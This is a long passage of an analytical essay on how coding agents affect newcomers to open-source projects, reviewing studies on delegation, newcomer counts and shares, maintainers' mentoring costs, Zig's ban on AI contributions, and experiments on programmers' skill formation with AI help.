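Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, provide some evidence on which tasks people delegate. Their sample, which runs to August 2025, contains 9,427 closed or merged agentic pull requests from 1,391 projects with at least 100 stars. They ranked 1,701 developers by how much of their project's pull-request work they had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral. They then used GPT-4 to classify the 6,819 merged pull requests by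 purpose.

Core developers mostly delegated chores to agents. Tests made up 21.8% of their agentic work and documentation 20.9%. Peripheral developers used agents about equally for bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests, at about 19% each.

"Peripheral" is misleading here, because these people weren't newcomers. The researchers left out anyone who hadn't opened a pull request before 2025. In about 93% of the merged cases, the developer who gave the agent its task also merged the result, which normally requires write access. So the study mostly describes people delegating work in projects where they already had the right to approve it.

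Bug fixes and documentation are also common first contributions, but we can't tell from that overlap how many tasks newcomers lost. Cynthia and colleagues recorded the purpose of each change but not its difficulty, and a bug fix can take three lines or three hundred. Some of the documentation and tests might never have been written without an agent, because programmers are notorious for putting both off, and in those cases the agent took no work away from Dorota.

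This loss would be hard to measure even with better data. A maintainer who notices a small bug and has an agent fix it the same day may never open an issue for it, so the task won't appear in any count of issues, labelled or not. A project could keep its beginner label, reject every contribution from outsiders' agents and still run short of small bugs. The shortage would show up, if at all, in the number of newcomers.

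## Whether fewer newcomers arrive after a project adopts agents

After a project starts using agents, it might get fewer newcomers for reasons unrelated to the agents. Its software may be losing popularity, or a rival may have appeared. To measure the agents' effect, researchers need to estimate how many newcomers would have come if the project had not adopted agents.

In the summer of 2026, two teams published estimates, eight days apart, of how adopting agents affects newcomers. One found no significant fall in the number of newcomers. The other found that newcomers' share of participation had dropped by 3.7 percentage points. Both results can be true, because newcomers' share can fall even if their number stays the same.

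### Comparing adopters with similar projects

Both teams used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in projects that adopted agents with the change in projects that didn't. Suppose twenty projects like Dorota's calendar converter adopt an agent. They average 40 newcomers in the year before and 34 in the year after. Over the same period, the average in twenty similar projects that don't adopt one falls from 40 to 36. The average fell by six among adopters and by four among the others, so the estimated effect of adoption is two fewer newcomers per project.

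This comparison only works if the adopters would also have lost four newcomers without the agent. This assumption, called parallel trends, can't be checked directly because nobody can see what those twenty projects would otherwise have done. Researchers can check whether newcomer numbers in the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. They also usually match each adopter with projects that resemble it.

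Figures from Khosravani and Mockus show why a comparison group matters. Four projects that adopted OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had 151 commits in total in the months before adoption and 752 in the months after. In one of them, commits rose 103-fold. Khosravani and Mockus warn against reading their before-and-after figures as effects of the agent, and that rise looks more like the result of someone starting work on the project.

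### The number of newcomers

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, searched GitHub for the configuration files that projects write for agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They dated adoption from the first commit of such a file and found 1,888 adopters. For the main analysis, they compared the 603 adopters that had a genuine history before adoption with similar projects that hadn't adopted an agent.

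The number of newcomers didn't fall significantly under any method the researchers tried. The estimates ranged from a small increase to a slight decrease, which came from the most cautious way of allowing for existing trends. Onboarding, retention and the number of "good first issue" labels didn't change either, though the label was rare and the researchers couldn't test it for parallel trends. The labelling result is consistent with the decline that Hoshikawa and colleagues found, because that decline began before coding agents and could have affected both groups of projects.

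Agents might also deter newcomers by making code harder to read, and Xu and colleagues tested this with two measures. Cognitive complexity, which scores how hard a function is to follow, for example because of nested conditions, rose by about 11% in Python code. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a function, rose by 3% to 4% across all languages. The number of newcomers didn't fall even in the groups of projects where these measures rose.

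These increases are modest, and someone fixing a single function might not notice them. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) had earlier estimated a larger increase, of about 39% in cognitive complexity. We can't tell from Xu's result how newcomers would react to a change of that size.

The averages could also hide losses in the projects that use agents most. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, a small group of projects accounted for most of the agentic pull requests. If a fifth of Xu's adopters used agents heavily and lost a tenth of their newcomers, while the rest lost none, the average loss would be 2%. A study of 603 projects could easily miss a loss that small, though it would have been much more likely to detect a general collapse.

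### The share of newcomers

*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) covers 11,097 repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Projects adopt agents at different times, which can distort a simple difference-in-differences estimate because early adopters are in the comparison group for later ones. The paper uses a method by the economists Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham that avoids this problem.

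Researchers found no significant change in the number of human contributors after projects adopted coding agents. Newcomers' share of participation immediately fell by 3.7 percentage points and then stayed near that lower level.

What this means for newcomers depends on what the share is a share of. Take a hypothetical project where newcomers start at 20%:

| What the share is out of | Before | After | Newcomers' contribution |
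|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests, including agents' | 20 of 100 | 20 of 123, after agents add 23 | Unchanged |
| People's pull requests only | 20 of 100 | 20 of 123, after regular contributors add 23 | Unchanged |
| People | 20 of 100 | About 16 of 100 | Down by almost a fifth |

The share of newcomers falls by about 3.7 points in every row, but the number of newcomers falls only in the last one. In that row the total stays at 100 people, in line with what Zhang and colleagues found for contributors overall, so a smaller share means fewer newcomers.

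The study's abstract links a fall in the overall human share to the build-up of AI-generated pull requests. This resembles the first row, but the abstract doesn't define the newcomer share, and the first row doesn't fit the other estimates well. It would reduce people's share of pull requests from 100% to 81%, whereas the reported fall is only about 1.9 points. If the newcomer and human shares have the same denominator, extra agent pull requests can't be the whole explanation. Newcomers are part of the human total, so their share could fall by more points than the human share only if regular contributors' share rose.

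Regular contributors may well have opened more pull requests, because many of them use agents under their own names. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that coding activity rose by a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Those figures are for commits, not pull requests, but regular contributors would need to open only 29% more pull requests than before to produce the second row.

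The scenario in the last row is still possible, but it would mean losing almost a fifth of newcomers, and Xu and colleagues counted newcomers directly and found no significant fall. Dilution is therefore the more likely explanation, and much of it probably comes from established developers who now produce more.

The fall in newcomers' share neither grew nor reversed over time, which is harder to explain. It should have grown if agents were gradually using up the beginner tasks, and reversed if regular contributors had only a temporary burst of output, like the one that *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found after projects adopted Cursor. Either a lasting increase in everybody else's output or an immediate and lasting loss of newcomers would fit this timing.

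The 3.7-point drop in the newcomer share can't by itself show that projects lost newcomers, though some readers have already taken it as proof. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's Codex agent that borrows the study's title, includes a diagram in which adoption leads to "Newcomer On-Ramp Eliminated".

### Before and after in small projects

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, had no comparison group, but they had more detail on how people used the tools. They studied repositories where developers had saved their conversations with AI coding assistants, and dated adoption from the first saved conversation. In the 608 projects that were already on GitHub before that conversation, the average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7.

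The increase was about three extra people for every ten projects, and the median stayed at one contributor. About 90% of the repositories in the sample dated from 2025 or later. A new project with a single author can hardly lose contributors, and it may well gain a second with or without AI. The count of active contributors also included everyone who made a commit, not only newcomers.

When the analysis was repeated on a group of more established projects, the share of contributors who were active fell from 87.9% to 74.1%, whereas it had risen in the main group. These 114 projects had five contributors and were three and a half years old on average. Older projects tend to accumulate people who have moved on, so the decline may not be an effect of AI either.

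Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers from these repositories, and 80% of respondents agreed that AI made them more comfortable making a first open-source contribution. Only 25 people replied, nearly all of them familiar with AI tools, but their answers suggest another possible reason for newcomer numbers to hold steady even if different people are arriving. Agents could be bringing in some people while taking beginner tasks from others.

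### What the comparisons could miss

In the example with twenty adopters, difference-in-differences subtracted the four newcomers that both groups of projects lost. It would have done so even if strangers' agents had caused that loss by taking small tasks everywhere. Sabău's experiment showed that keeping configuration files out of a project doesn't keep strangers' agents out. The method can therefore show that adopters did no worse than similar projects, but not that agents have had no effect on newcomers across open source.

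Regular contributors in the comparison projects may be using agents too. Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, found markers of AI use on about 4% of 308,354 commits in packages that much other software depends on. In another sample of 15 large projects, the figure was about 1%. If the markers covered most AI use, it would contaminate the comparison group only slightly. But developers can turn the markers off, and *Agentic Very Much!* found projects with commits by agents but no agent files. A search for configuration files would wrongly put those projects in the comparison group.

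The files also give only a rough date. A team may use agents for months before anybody writes one, in which case part of the effect falls in the "before" period. About half the projects in Fang's sample (632 of 1,240) had no usable "before" period because their first AI conversation took place on or before the day the repository appeared on GitHub. Earlier AI tools can also affect the results. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* dates adoption by a project's first agentic pull request, and it found large gains in speed only where agents were the first visible AI tool.

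Xu and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by dropping the two-thirds of adopters that lacked a genuine earlier history. That was sensible, but it limits their main result to established projects, and newer projects use agents most heavily.

Adopters also differ from other projects, and some of the differences are hard to match. Robbes and colleagues found signs of agents in 26% of projects up to a year old, compared with 8% of those more than a decade old. Adoption was about twice as common in the largest projects as in the smallest. Researchers can match projects on age and size, but they can't see a team's plans. A company might hire three programmers, start promoting its project and set up an agent in the same month. The newcomers brought in by the promotion could then hide a drop caused by the agent.

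Neither study could follow newcomers for very long. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, so a project that adopted it on the first day had about 16 months of history when Xu's study appeared. Unchanged retention over that time is good news about newcomers' first year, but it doesn't show how many will still be contributing after three years.

Agent use has also grown a lot since these studies. Zhang's data end in May 2026 and Xu's study came out at the start of July, partway through the six months in which agents' share of new pull requests on GitHub more than doubled. If agents crowd out newcomers only once they do much of a project's work, these studies were too early to detect it.

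### Newcomers who bring an agent

Some newcomers in these counts may be submitting an agent's work. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests that people wrote with AI agents to pull requests with no detected agent, from the same projects and period. People who had not previously contributed code to the project opened 67.5% of the pull requests written with agents and 61.0% of the others.

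Many of these people probably weren't newcomers, though. Gao and colleagues checked who had code in a project only once, just before its first AI-co-authored pull request. Someone who joined the next day and contributed every week would still count as having no earlier code. Only about 1,800 people opened the nearly 24,000 AI-co-authored pull requests, an average of 13 each. Merged pull requests from people with no earlier code were accepted in about four hours on average, usually without a comment from anybody else, and few maintainers would accept a stranger's code that readily.

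The blog post *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip* (dparkmit, 2026) gives a clearer example of a newcomer with an agent. dparkmit, a former product manager who returned to programming after a stroke, used one Claude program to write specifications and another to implement them. While setting up Dify, a platform for building AI applications, dparkmit found that one plugin rejected a valid key. The obvious fix would have broken the plugin for existing users, so dparkmit discarded it and submitted a smaller one, which a maintainer merged within a day.

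Dorota needed a reviewer to tell her that her first fix would harm other programs. dparkmit worked out something similar before submitting anything, but had decades of experience in software. A study that counts newcomers would count each of them as one newcomer, the same as somebody who pasted in an agent's first attempt without reading it.

dparkmit also had Claude analyse about 143,000 pull requests that outsiders had sent to 18 AI projects. At most of these projects, outsiders were submitting two to three times as many in 2026 as in 2025. But in 2026 almost all the projects merged fewer than half of the first pull requests they decided on, while before that the rates had ranged from 35% to 83%. The extra volume doesn't explain the drop very well, because the two busiest projects had the smallest falls. dparkmit looked for another cause and didn't find one.

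A count of newcomers can include everyone who opens a first pull request or only those who get one merged, and the two counts can show different trends. Suppose 100 people used to open a first pull request each year and the project merged 50 of those requests. Now 200 people open one and the project still merges 50. A researcher who counts newcomers by their first merged change will see no difference, although the number of people turned away has tripled from 50 to 150.

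### Newcomers who never become visible

All of these counts start with a commit or a pull request, but many people used to make contact with a project earlier, by asking a question. Mara Averick, who leads work on contributor experience at stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing, argues that AI is removing this first contact. People who got stuck used to ask for help in a forum or an issue. That was how the project's members found out about them, and the replies let them know there was a community they could join. Now a chatbot solves the problem, and the two sides don't learn about each other.

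Dorota might have asked a chatbot how to stop the crash and learned to add an end time to each event before converting the file. She would then never have opened the list of issues, so the label inviting her to fix the crash would have made no difference.

Averick accepts that most users never wanted to contribute and don't owe a project anything. But the project loses the few who would have become contributors, because maintainers can't invite people they don't know about. These users also differ from the silent readers forums have always had, who could at least see the community.

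The stdlib team reached this view after more than a hundred interviews with maintainers, contributors and users over seven weeks. Averick also cites a study of Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024). They compared activity there with activity on Russian- and Chinese-language equivalents, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those sites.

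This is good evidence that chatbots replaced public questions, partly because the comparison sites were much less exposed to ChatGPT than today's open-source projects are to agents. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and people who ask questions on Stack Overflow won't necessarily go on to join a project.

The other figures come from *The AI Shockwave in Open Source Communities*, a talk Wagner and Allen gave in early 2026 at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels. They discussed the community around Grafana Labs, which makes widely used monitoring software. Allen had come to expect the community to grow by 8% to 18% a quarter, but in one quarter the number of people entering it dropped by 27%. Visits to the website from search engines and similar sources had fallen by about 30%, and the speakers attributed much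 of this to people asking chatbots their questions instead. The experienced members were still there, but Allen compared the situation to a country with a falling birth rate, where the shortage of adults comes later.

The talk's abstract says that early engagement is dropping across open source, "sometimes sharply". The speakers' numbers cover one quarter at one company, and their other evidence was mainly the decline of Stack Overflow. They measured how many people entered the community, not how many contributed code. They had added AI answers to Grafana's chat and forum the year before, and they wondered aloud whether this had caused some of the drop. An audience member suggested that changes to Grafana's products might have driven people away. Allen had no breakdown of why people leave.

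Even so, Averick's argument is compatible with Xu and colleagues' results. People can ask a chatbot about a project whether or not its maintainers have adopted an agent, so any loss of newcomers would affect both groups in the comparison and cancel out. The argument would be wrong if most of the people who stopped asking were never going to contribute, or if those who were going to contribute started some other way.

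Someone in the FOSDEM audience raised the second possibility, that a user with a language model's help might fix the problem without asking anybody and first talk to the maintainers when submitting the change. Wagner agreed that some people could move faster this way, but thought most would still need an earlier point of contact. To find out who is right, a project could check what proportion of its past contributors asked a question before their first pull request, and whether that proportion has changed. Wagner and Allen reported no such figure for Grafana.

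## Whether mentoring newcomers still repays maintainers

A newcomer who does open a pull request still needs somebody to correct it. Dorota's maintainer gave up time correcting hers, hoping she would contribute again.

### A first review as an investment

We can treat that decision as an investment, and measure everything in hours of maintainers' time:

*expected return = (chance that the newcomer stays × value of their later work) + value of the present patch − time spent*

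Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a maintainer spends two hours correcting a newcomer's first patch (a proposed change to the code) and saves the ten minutes it would take to write the fix. Suppose also that 6% of newcomers stay, close to the three-year rate that Bao and colleagues found, and that each one who stays eventually saves the maintainers 100 hours, after subtracting the time spent reviewing their later work. The expected return per newcomer is then 6 hours plus 10 minutes minus 2 hours, or about 4.2 hours.

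The maintainers spend 200 hours mentoring 100 newcomers. They get back about 17 hours in patches and 600 hours from the six people who stay, but they lose time on the other 94. If fewer than about 2% stayed, mentoring would take more time than it saved.

Open-source projects get most of their work from a few people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits.

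The example attributes everything those six people do later to the review, although some of them might have stayed after a much shorter reply. A maintainer deciding how much to explain should count only how much the explanation raises the chance that a newcomer stays. Hao's estimates suggest that this increase is small, but it doesn't need to be large. If a long-term contributor is worth 100 hours, an increase of one percentage point is worth an hour of explaining.

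### Contributor poker

*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) defends the programming language Zig's ban on AI-written contributions with much the same reasoning. Loris Cro, who is in charge of community matters at the foundation that develops Zig, writes that maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to get a contributor's version ready to merge. Zig's maintainers still try to help newcomers with imperfect work, even when the project gets more pull requests than it can handle, because most of what a contributor gives a project comes later.

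Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the saying that poker players play the person, not the cards. The Zig project bets on the contributor much more than on the first pull request. Cro names two bets that succeeded. Ryan Liptak's work lets Zig users set a program's icon on Windows, and Frank Denis worked on the language's cryptography library, a contribution whose value Cro wouldn't know how to estimate.

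Zig forbids language models in issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker, even for translation. Cro explains that maintainers need to trust contributors to know the code, to think a change through rather than just get it past the automatic tests, and to help if somebody finds a problem after the merge. Most of the AI contributions Zig received came from people who didn't seem likely to do any of this. Some of the code didn't compile, and some first pull requests were 10,000 lines long. Other pull requests looked fine until maintainers asked questions and the contributors passed on a language model's mistaken answers. Some of those contributors had said they weren't using one.

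Cro accepts that someone who uses AI could still be a good contributor. But he thinks it is irrational for Zig to bet on AI users when it has a huge pool of other newcomers who don't carry that risk. He gives no counts, so we can't tell how much worse a bet the AI users were.

Some critics said the ban was pointless because nobody can know whether AI wrote a contribution. Cro replies that they have missed the point, but doesn't explain why. He presumably means that someone who secretly uses AI but understands the change and answers questions well is still worth mentoring, so it does little harm if the maintainers never find out. That seems right, but maintainers still have to spend time finding out which contributors understand their own patches.

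### What agents change in the calculation

Agents affect several parts of the investment at once. The table continues the invented example, keeping the earlier assumption that a maintainer with an agent needs only two minutes for the calendar fix. It also includes newcomers who submit an agent's work and never return. The maintainer can't tell them apart from the other newcomers, and each review still takes two hours.

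| Situation | Chance that a submitter stays | Time the patch saves | Expected return per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 6% | 10 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| The maintainer could use an agent | 6% | 2 minutes | 4.0 hours |
| Half of submitters will never return | 3% | 2 minutes | 1.0 hour |
| Two-thirds of submitters will never return | 2% | 2 minutes | About zero |

The patch is the least important part of a beginner's task. In a blog post about Cro's argument, Willison (2026) repeats a question he had seen elsewhere about why a maintainer should review a patch written mostly by a language model when the maintainer's own model could solve the same problem. The difference is eight minutes for the calendar fix, but it matters much more for large changes. A two-hour review used to save the maintainer time if the feature would have taken them ten hours to write, even if the contributor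 then disappeared. It no longer does if the maintainer can now get the same feature from an agent with one hour's work.

Most of the damage in the table comes from the lower chance that a submitter stays. A careful first patch used to be some evidence of effort, but an agent can now produce one in minutes. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers which signals would make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. Of these reviewers, 82.4% rated a professional response to the first feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% rated testing evidence that way. Only 23.4% said the same of an active GitHub profile, and 21.3% of a stated wish to keep contributing or become a maintainer.

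How a newcomer responds to feedback is probably the better guide, but a maintainer has to give some feedback before seeing the response. Asking a question first takes less effort. If they suspected that a newcomer had used AI for a one-off contribution, 55.6% of the respondents would want the newcomer to show that they understood the change before getting a review. Zig's experience suggests this can work while agents' answers contain obvious mistakes, but it will work less well as the answers improve.

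Submissions from people who won't stay can take review time from people who might, even if each review still has a positive expected return. Suppose the maintainers have 200 hours a year for newcomers, enough for 100 first reviews. If 100 newcomers submit work and each has a 6% chance of staying, the maintainers can expect to gain six long-term contributors. If another 100 people submit agents' work and never return, the maintainers still have time for only 100 reviews. If they choose at random, they can expect to gain three long-term contributors and leave about 50 of the original newcomers without an answer.

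Zig struggled to review pull requests even before AI made the problem worse. Cro writes that good pull requests have waited a long time for review, and that Zig may have lost valuable contributors as a result. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people whose pull requests had not been accepted. About 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

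The value of a long-term contributor could change too. Many of Dorota's thirty pull requests would save the maintainers less time if an agent could write them. But in a project with twice as many pull requests to check, a second reviewer would save them more. If she saved them 200 hours instead of 100, mentoring would save at least as much time as it takes even if only 1% of submitters stayed.

### What a ban gives up

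Willison calls Cro's post the best explanation he has seen for a blanket ban, but takes its argument further. He writes that even if a language model helps somebody submit a perfect pull request, the time Zig spends reviewing it doesn't help the project gain trustworthy contributors. This is too strong, because dparkmit used Claude for the Dify plugin and still spotted the danger in the obvious fix, so a maintainer would have good reason to want that person back.

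A ban on AI use could turn away newcomers who would have become long-term contributors. Whether it is worth that loss depends on how much reviewing time a project has. Suppose 100 newcomers don't use AI and 6% of them would stay, while another 100 use it and 3% would stay. If the maintainers have time to review work from only 100 of them, a ban gives the project six long-term contributors, compared with four or five on average if the maintainers choose at random. If they have time for all 200, the project ends up with three fewer long-term contributors under a ban.

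Cro's argument also depends on having enough newcomers who don't use AI. If only 20 of the 200 avoid AI, a ban leaves the project with about one long-term contributor a year, while reviewing 100 at random would give it about three. Zig is a popular project with more pull requests than it can review, so the ban may well make sense there for now. A ban would be harder to justify on these grounds for a small project like Dorota's calendar converter.

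A ban may also lead some people who would otherwise use AI to write the change themselves. The project would then lose fewer newcomers than in these examples, and those people would get more practice.

Zig's ban seemed to deprive it of a significant improvement from the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Bun was then perhaps the best-known project written in Zig, and Anthropic had bought it in December 2025. Its developers, who use AI heavily, maintain their own version of Zig. They made the compiler, the program that turns Zig code into something a computer can run, do more of its work in parallel, which made compiling Bun four times faster. They announced that, because of the ban, they didn't plan to offer the patch to Zig.

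Willison later updated his post with a core Zig contributor's explanation that the project wouldn't have accepted that patch anyway. Zig had long planned to run this part of the compiler in parallel, but doing so affects the design of the language itself. So Zig probably would have rejected the patch even without the ban. The case is also a poor test of Zig's bet on newcomers, because Bun's developers were already experienced.

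Another reply to Cro is that agents could give maintainers more time to teach. A maintainer who hands tests and documentation to an agent could spend the afternoon explaining the calendar standard to Dorota. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, has published a similar argument about engineering teams. If code takes almost no time to write, a team could use the saved time to discuss changes and keep up with how its systems work.

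Mentoring newcomers would be a good use of the time that coding agents save, but maintainers save time only on work they delegate to agents themselves. When a stranger uses an agent to contribute, the stranger saves time and the maintainer has another pull request to read.

### Where the time went in companies

Companies have better records than volunteer projects of how people's work changes when they adopt agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses about 300 million work records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The two economists used difference-in-differences, with later adopters and non-adopters as the comparison group.

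In the August version of the paper, agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks the firms finished didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to get longer either, so bigger tasks are unlikely to explain the gap.

Much of the extra effort went into review. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, review took 49% longer on average and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes rose by 12 percentage points, from 13% before adoption. The pull requests weren't significantly larger.

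Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that the new version covers 655 firms and shows code output rising by 44% and finished tasks by 13.7%, a result the economists consider borderline. So companies may now be getting somewhat more finished work from agents, though still much less than the growth in code would suggest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a similar pattern in separate data from GitHub, where commits rose by 180% with autonomous agents but the number of projects rose by only 50%.

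The revised paper also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Agents did free some time, as Honeycomb assumes, but these firms seem to have put much of it into checking the additional code. Adding reviewers quickly would be difficult, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

One junior engineer told the economists in an interview that people could produce commits very quickly, but only one senior engineer was allowed to approve changes on the project, and that person could look at the junior's work about once a week. In Tan's open-source study, experts typically replied within hours. A beginner who waits a week may have built several more changes on the same mistake before anyone points it out.

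This is one person's account, and we don't know how long juniors at that company waited before it adopted agents. The company had also started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-written commits caused outages. Some of the wait could therefore come from the approval rule, and stricter rules may also explain some of the longer reviews at other firms.

Engineers elsewhere also complain about a shortage of reviewing time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

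### Whether mentoring has actually fallen

Mentoring may not decline when the reviewing load grows. The rise in comments at the firms Chen and Stratton studied could mean that seniors are teaching more. It could also mean that they are writing short requests for fixes that the code's author pastes into an agent, and the number of comments doesn't show which is happening.

There is evidence that open-source projects have become less willing to accept work from occasional contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. But merge rates don't measure mentoring, because a maintainer can explain a rejection in detail or accept a patch without comment.

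Rahman's own survey comes closest. It covered 239 code reviewers in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed AI had largely written. The researchers asked how reviewers' communication changes when they review such work. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer, 54 (27.7%) described becoming more direct or doing less teaching. One said reviewing AI's work was "purely transactional", while reviewing people's work needed empathy and explanation.

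Far fewer people described a loss of mentoring when the researchers asked which review practices they had adopted or stopped. Twelve of 200 (6%) mentioned replacing educational comments with checklists or other brief feedback. The difference may come partly from the wording, because the first question was about how people treat AI-written work and the second was about what they had changed. Neither figure measures how much less mentoring newcomers received.

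It also matters who loses the mentoring. In another part of the survey, 73 of 128 people (57%) said they were more willing to explain things and give detailed feedback when they could see that the contributor had made an effort. If reviewers stop explaining things only to people who paste in an agent's output and never read the replies, the pipeline loses very little, and reviewers might have more time for Dorota. The loss would be greater if they mistook her for one of those people, or if she was learning while using an agent and they assumed she wasn't.

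The survey can't show how often that happens because it was conducted only once, relied on people's own accounts and included some leading questions, such as one about low-effort AI submissions. Respondents may also have wanted to appear fair to newcomers.

Nobody seems to have directly measured a fall in mentoring since agents arrived. Researchers could look for one in the old discussions on public projects, which are still available. They could compare maintainers' comments on first pull requests from before and after agents became common, counting how many explain a reason and how many just ask for a change. They would still need to find out whether the newcomer had read the explanation or handed it straight to an agent.

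## What programmers learn when an agent writes the code

A newcomer who pastes a maintainer's comments into an agent may still end up with a correct change. Dorota could have got her calendar fix merged that way without learning why an event with no end time has no duration. If a stranger later submitted a change with the same one-hour guess, she would probably approve it.

To catch that mistake, she has to read someone else's code, find the fault and explain why another design is better. Several research teams have tested whether people build skills like these when AI does part of the work. Most used chatbots instead of agents, and most gave the final test in the same session. They also tested people's ability to find faults and recall code much more than their ability to explain a design.

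### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. More than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years, so they resembled experienced programmers joining a new project more than beginners.

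Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had a chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot ran GPT-4o, could see their code and could write a complete solution on request. The other half had the same written instructions and could search the web. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was supposed to work as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library. The researchers left out questions about writing code because a programmer can easily look up the syntax.

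Anthropic, whose fellowship programme included the research, reports that the AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. A gap this large would be unlikely if the chatbot made no difference (p = 0.01), but its true size is uncertain with only 26 people in each group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, everyone with the chatbot completed the second task, while four people without it ran out of time.

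The largest gap was in the debugging questions and the smallest in code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but their explanation is plausible. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling an asynchronous function without waiting for its result. Someone who has made and fixed that mistake is more likely to spot it in other people's code.

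Experiments like this are hard to run without supervision. In two of the pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Asking for code or for explanations

The recordings also showed that people used the chatbot in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

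| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
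| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The researchers randomly assigned only access to the chatbot. Participants chose how to use it, so the results don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who already half understands asynchronous programming can ask a good question about it, but someone who is lost may only be able to paste in the error message. The people who kept asking for fixes had the lowest scores and took the longest, so some of them were probably struggling from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people.

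Typing code seems to matter less for learning than thinking about it. Nine people pasted in the chatbot's code and nine retyped it, and the two groups had similar quiz scores.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke is puzzled that some AI users retyped the code, and he points out that this hid a gain in speed. Without the people who retyped, he writes, the AI users were 25% faster than the group without AI. That comparison isn't randomized either, so the people who pasted the code may have been faster anyway, but he is right that people using an agent have nothing to retype.

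Goedecke also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already old. A newer model might have saved more time, but it's less clear that it would have helped anyone learn. GPT-4o could already write correct solutions to both tasks, and a better model would probably have left users with even fewer errors to learn from.

His best argument is that programmers who learn only 75% as much from each task may not learn less overall if they complete more tasks. They would need to complete a third more to break even. Chen and Stratton's revised estimate is that companies that adopted agents finished 13.7% more tasks, and at that rate a programmer would learn about 15% less. This assumes that learning adds up evenly from one task to the next, which it probably doesn't. Ten quick fixes in different parts of a project give a programmer a broader view of it, as Goedecke suggests, and a reviewer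 needs some of that breadth.

He doesn't dispute the main result. He thinks it's obvious that people learn less by handing a task to a model than by doing it themselves, and he suggests that programmers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their own code.

### When an agent edits the files

Shen and Tamkin didn't include an agent in their experiment, but they expected agents to reduce learning more than their chatbot did, because an agent needs even less from the person using it. Some of their participants took several minutes to write a single question, rereading the instructions and thinking about the task as they wrote.

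*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent with 54 computer science students, who built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The experiment therefore compared using an agent with writing most of the code by hand while getting some help from AI.

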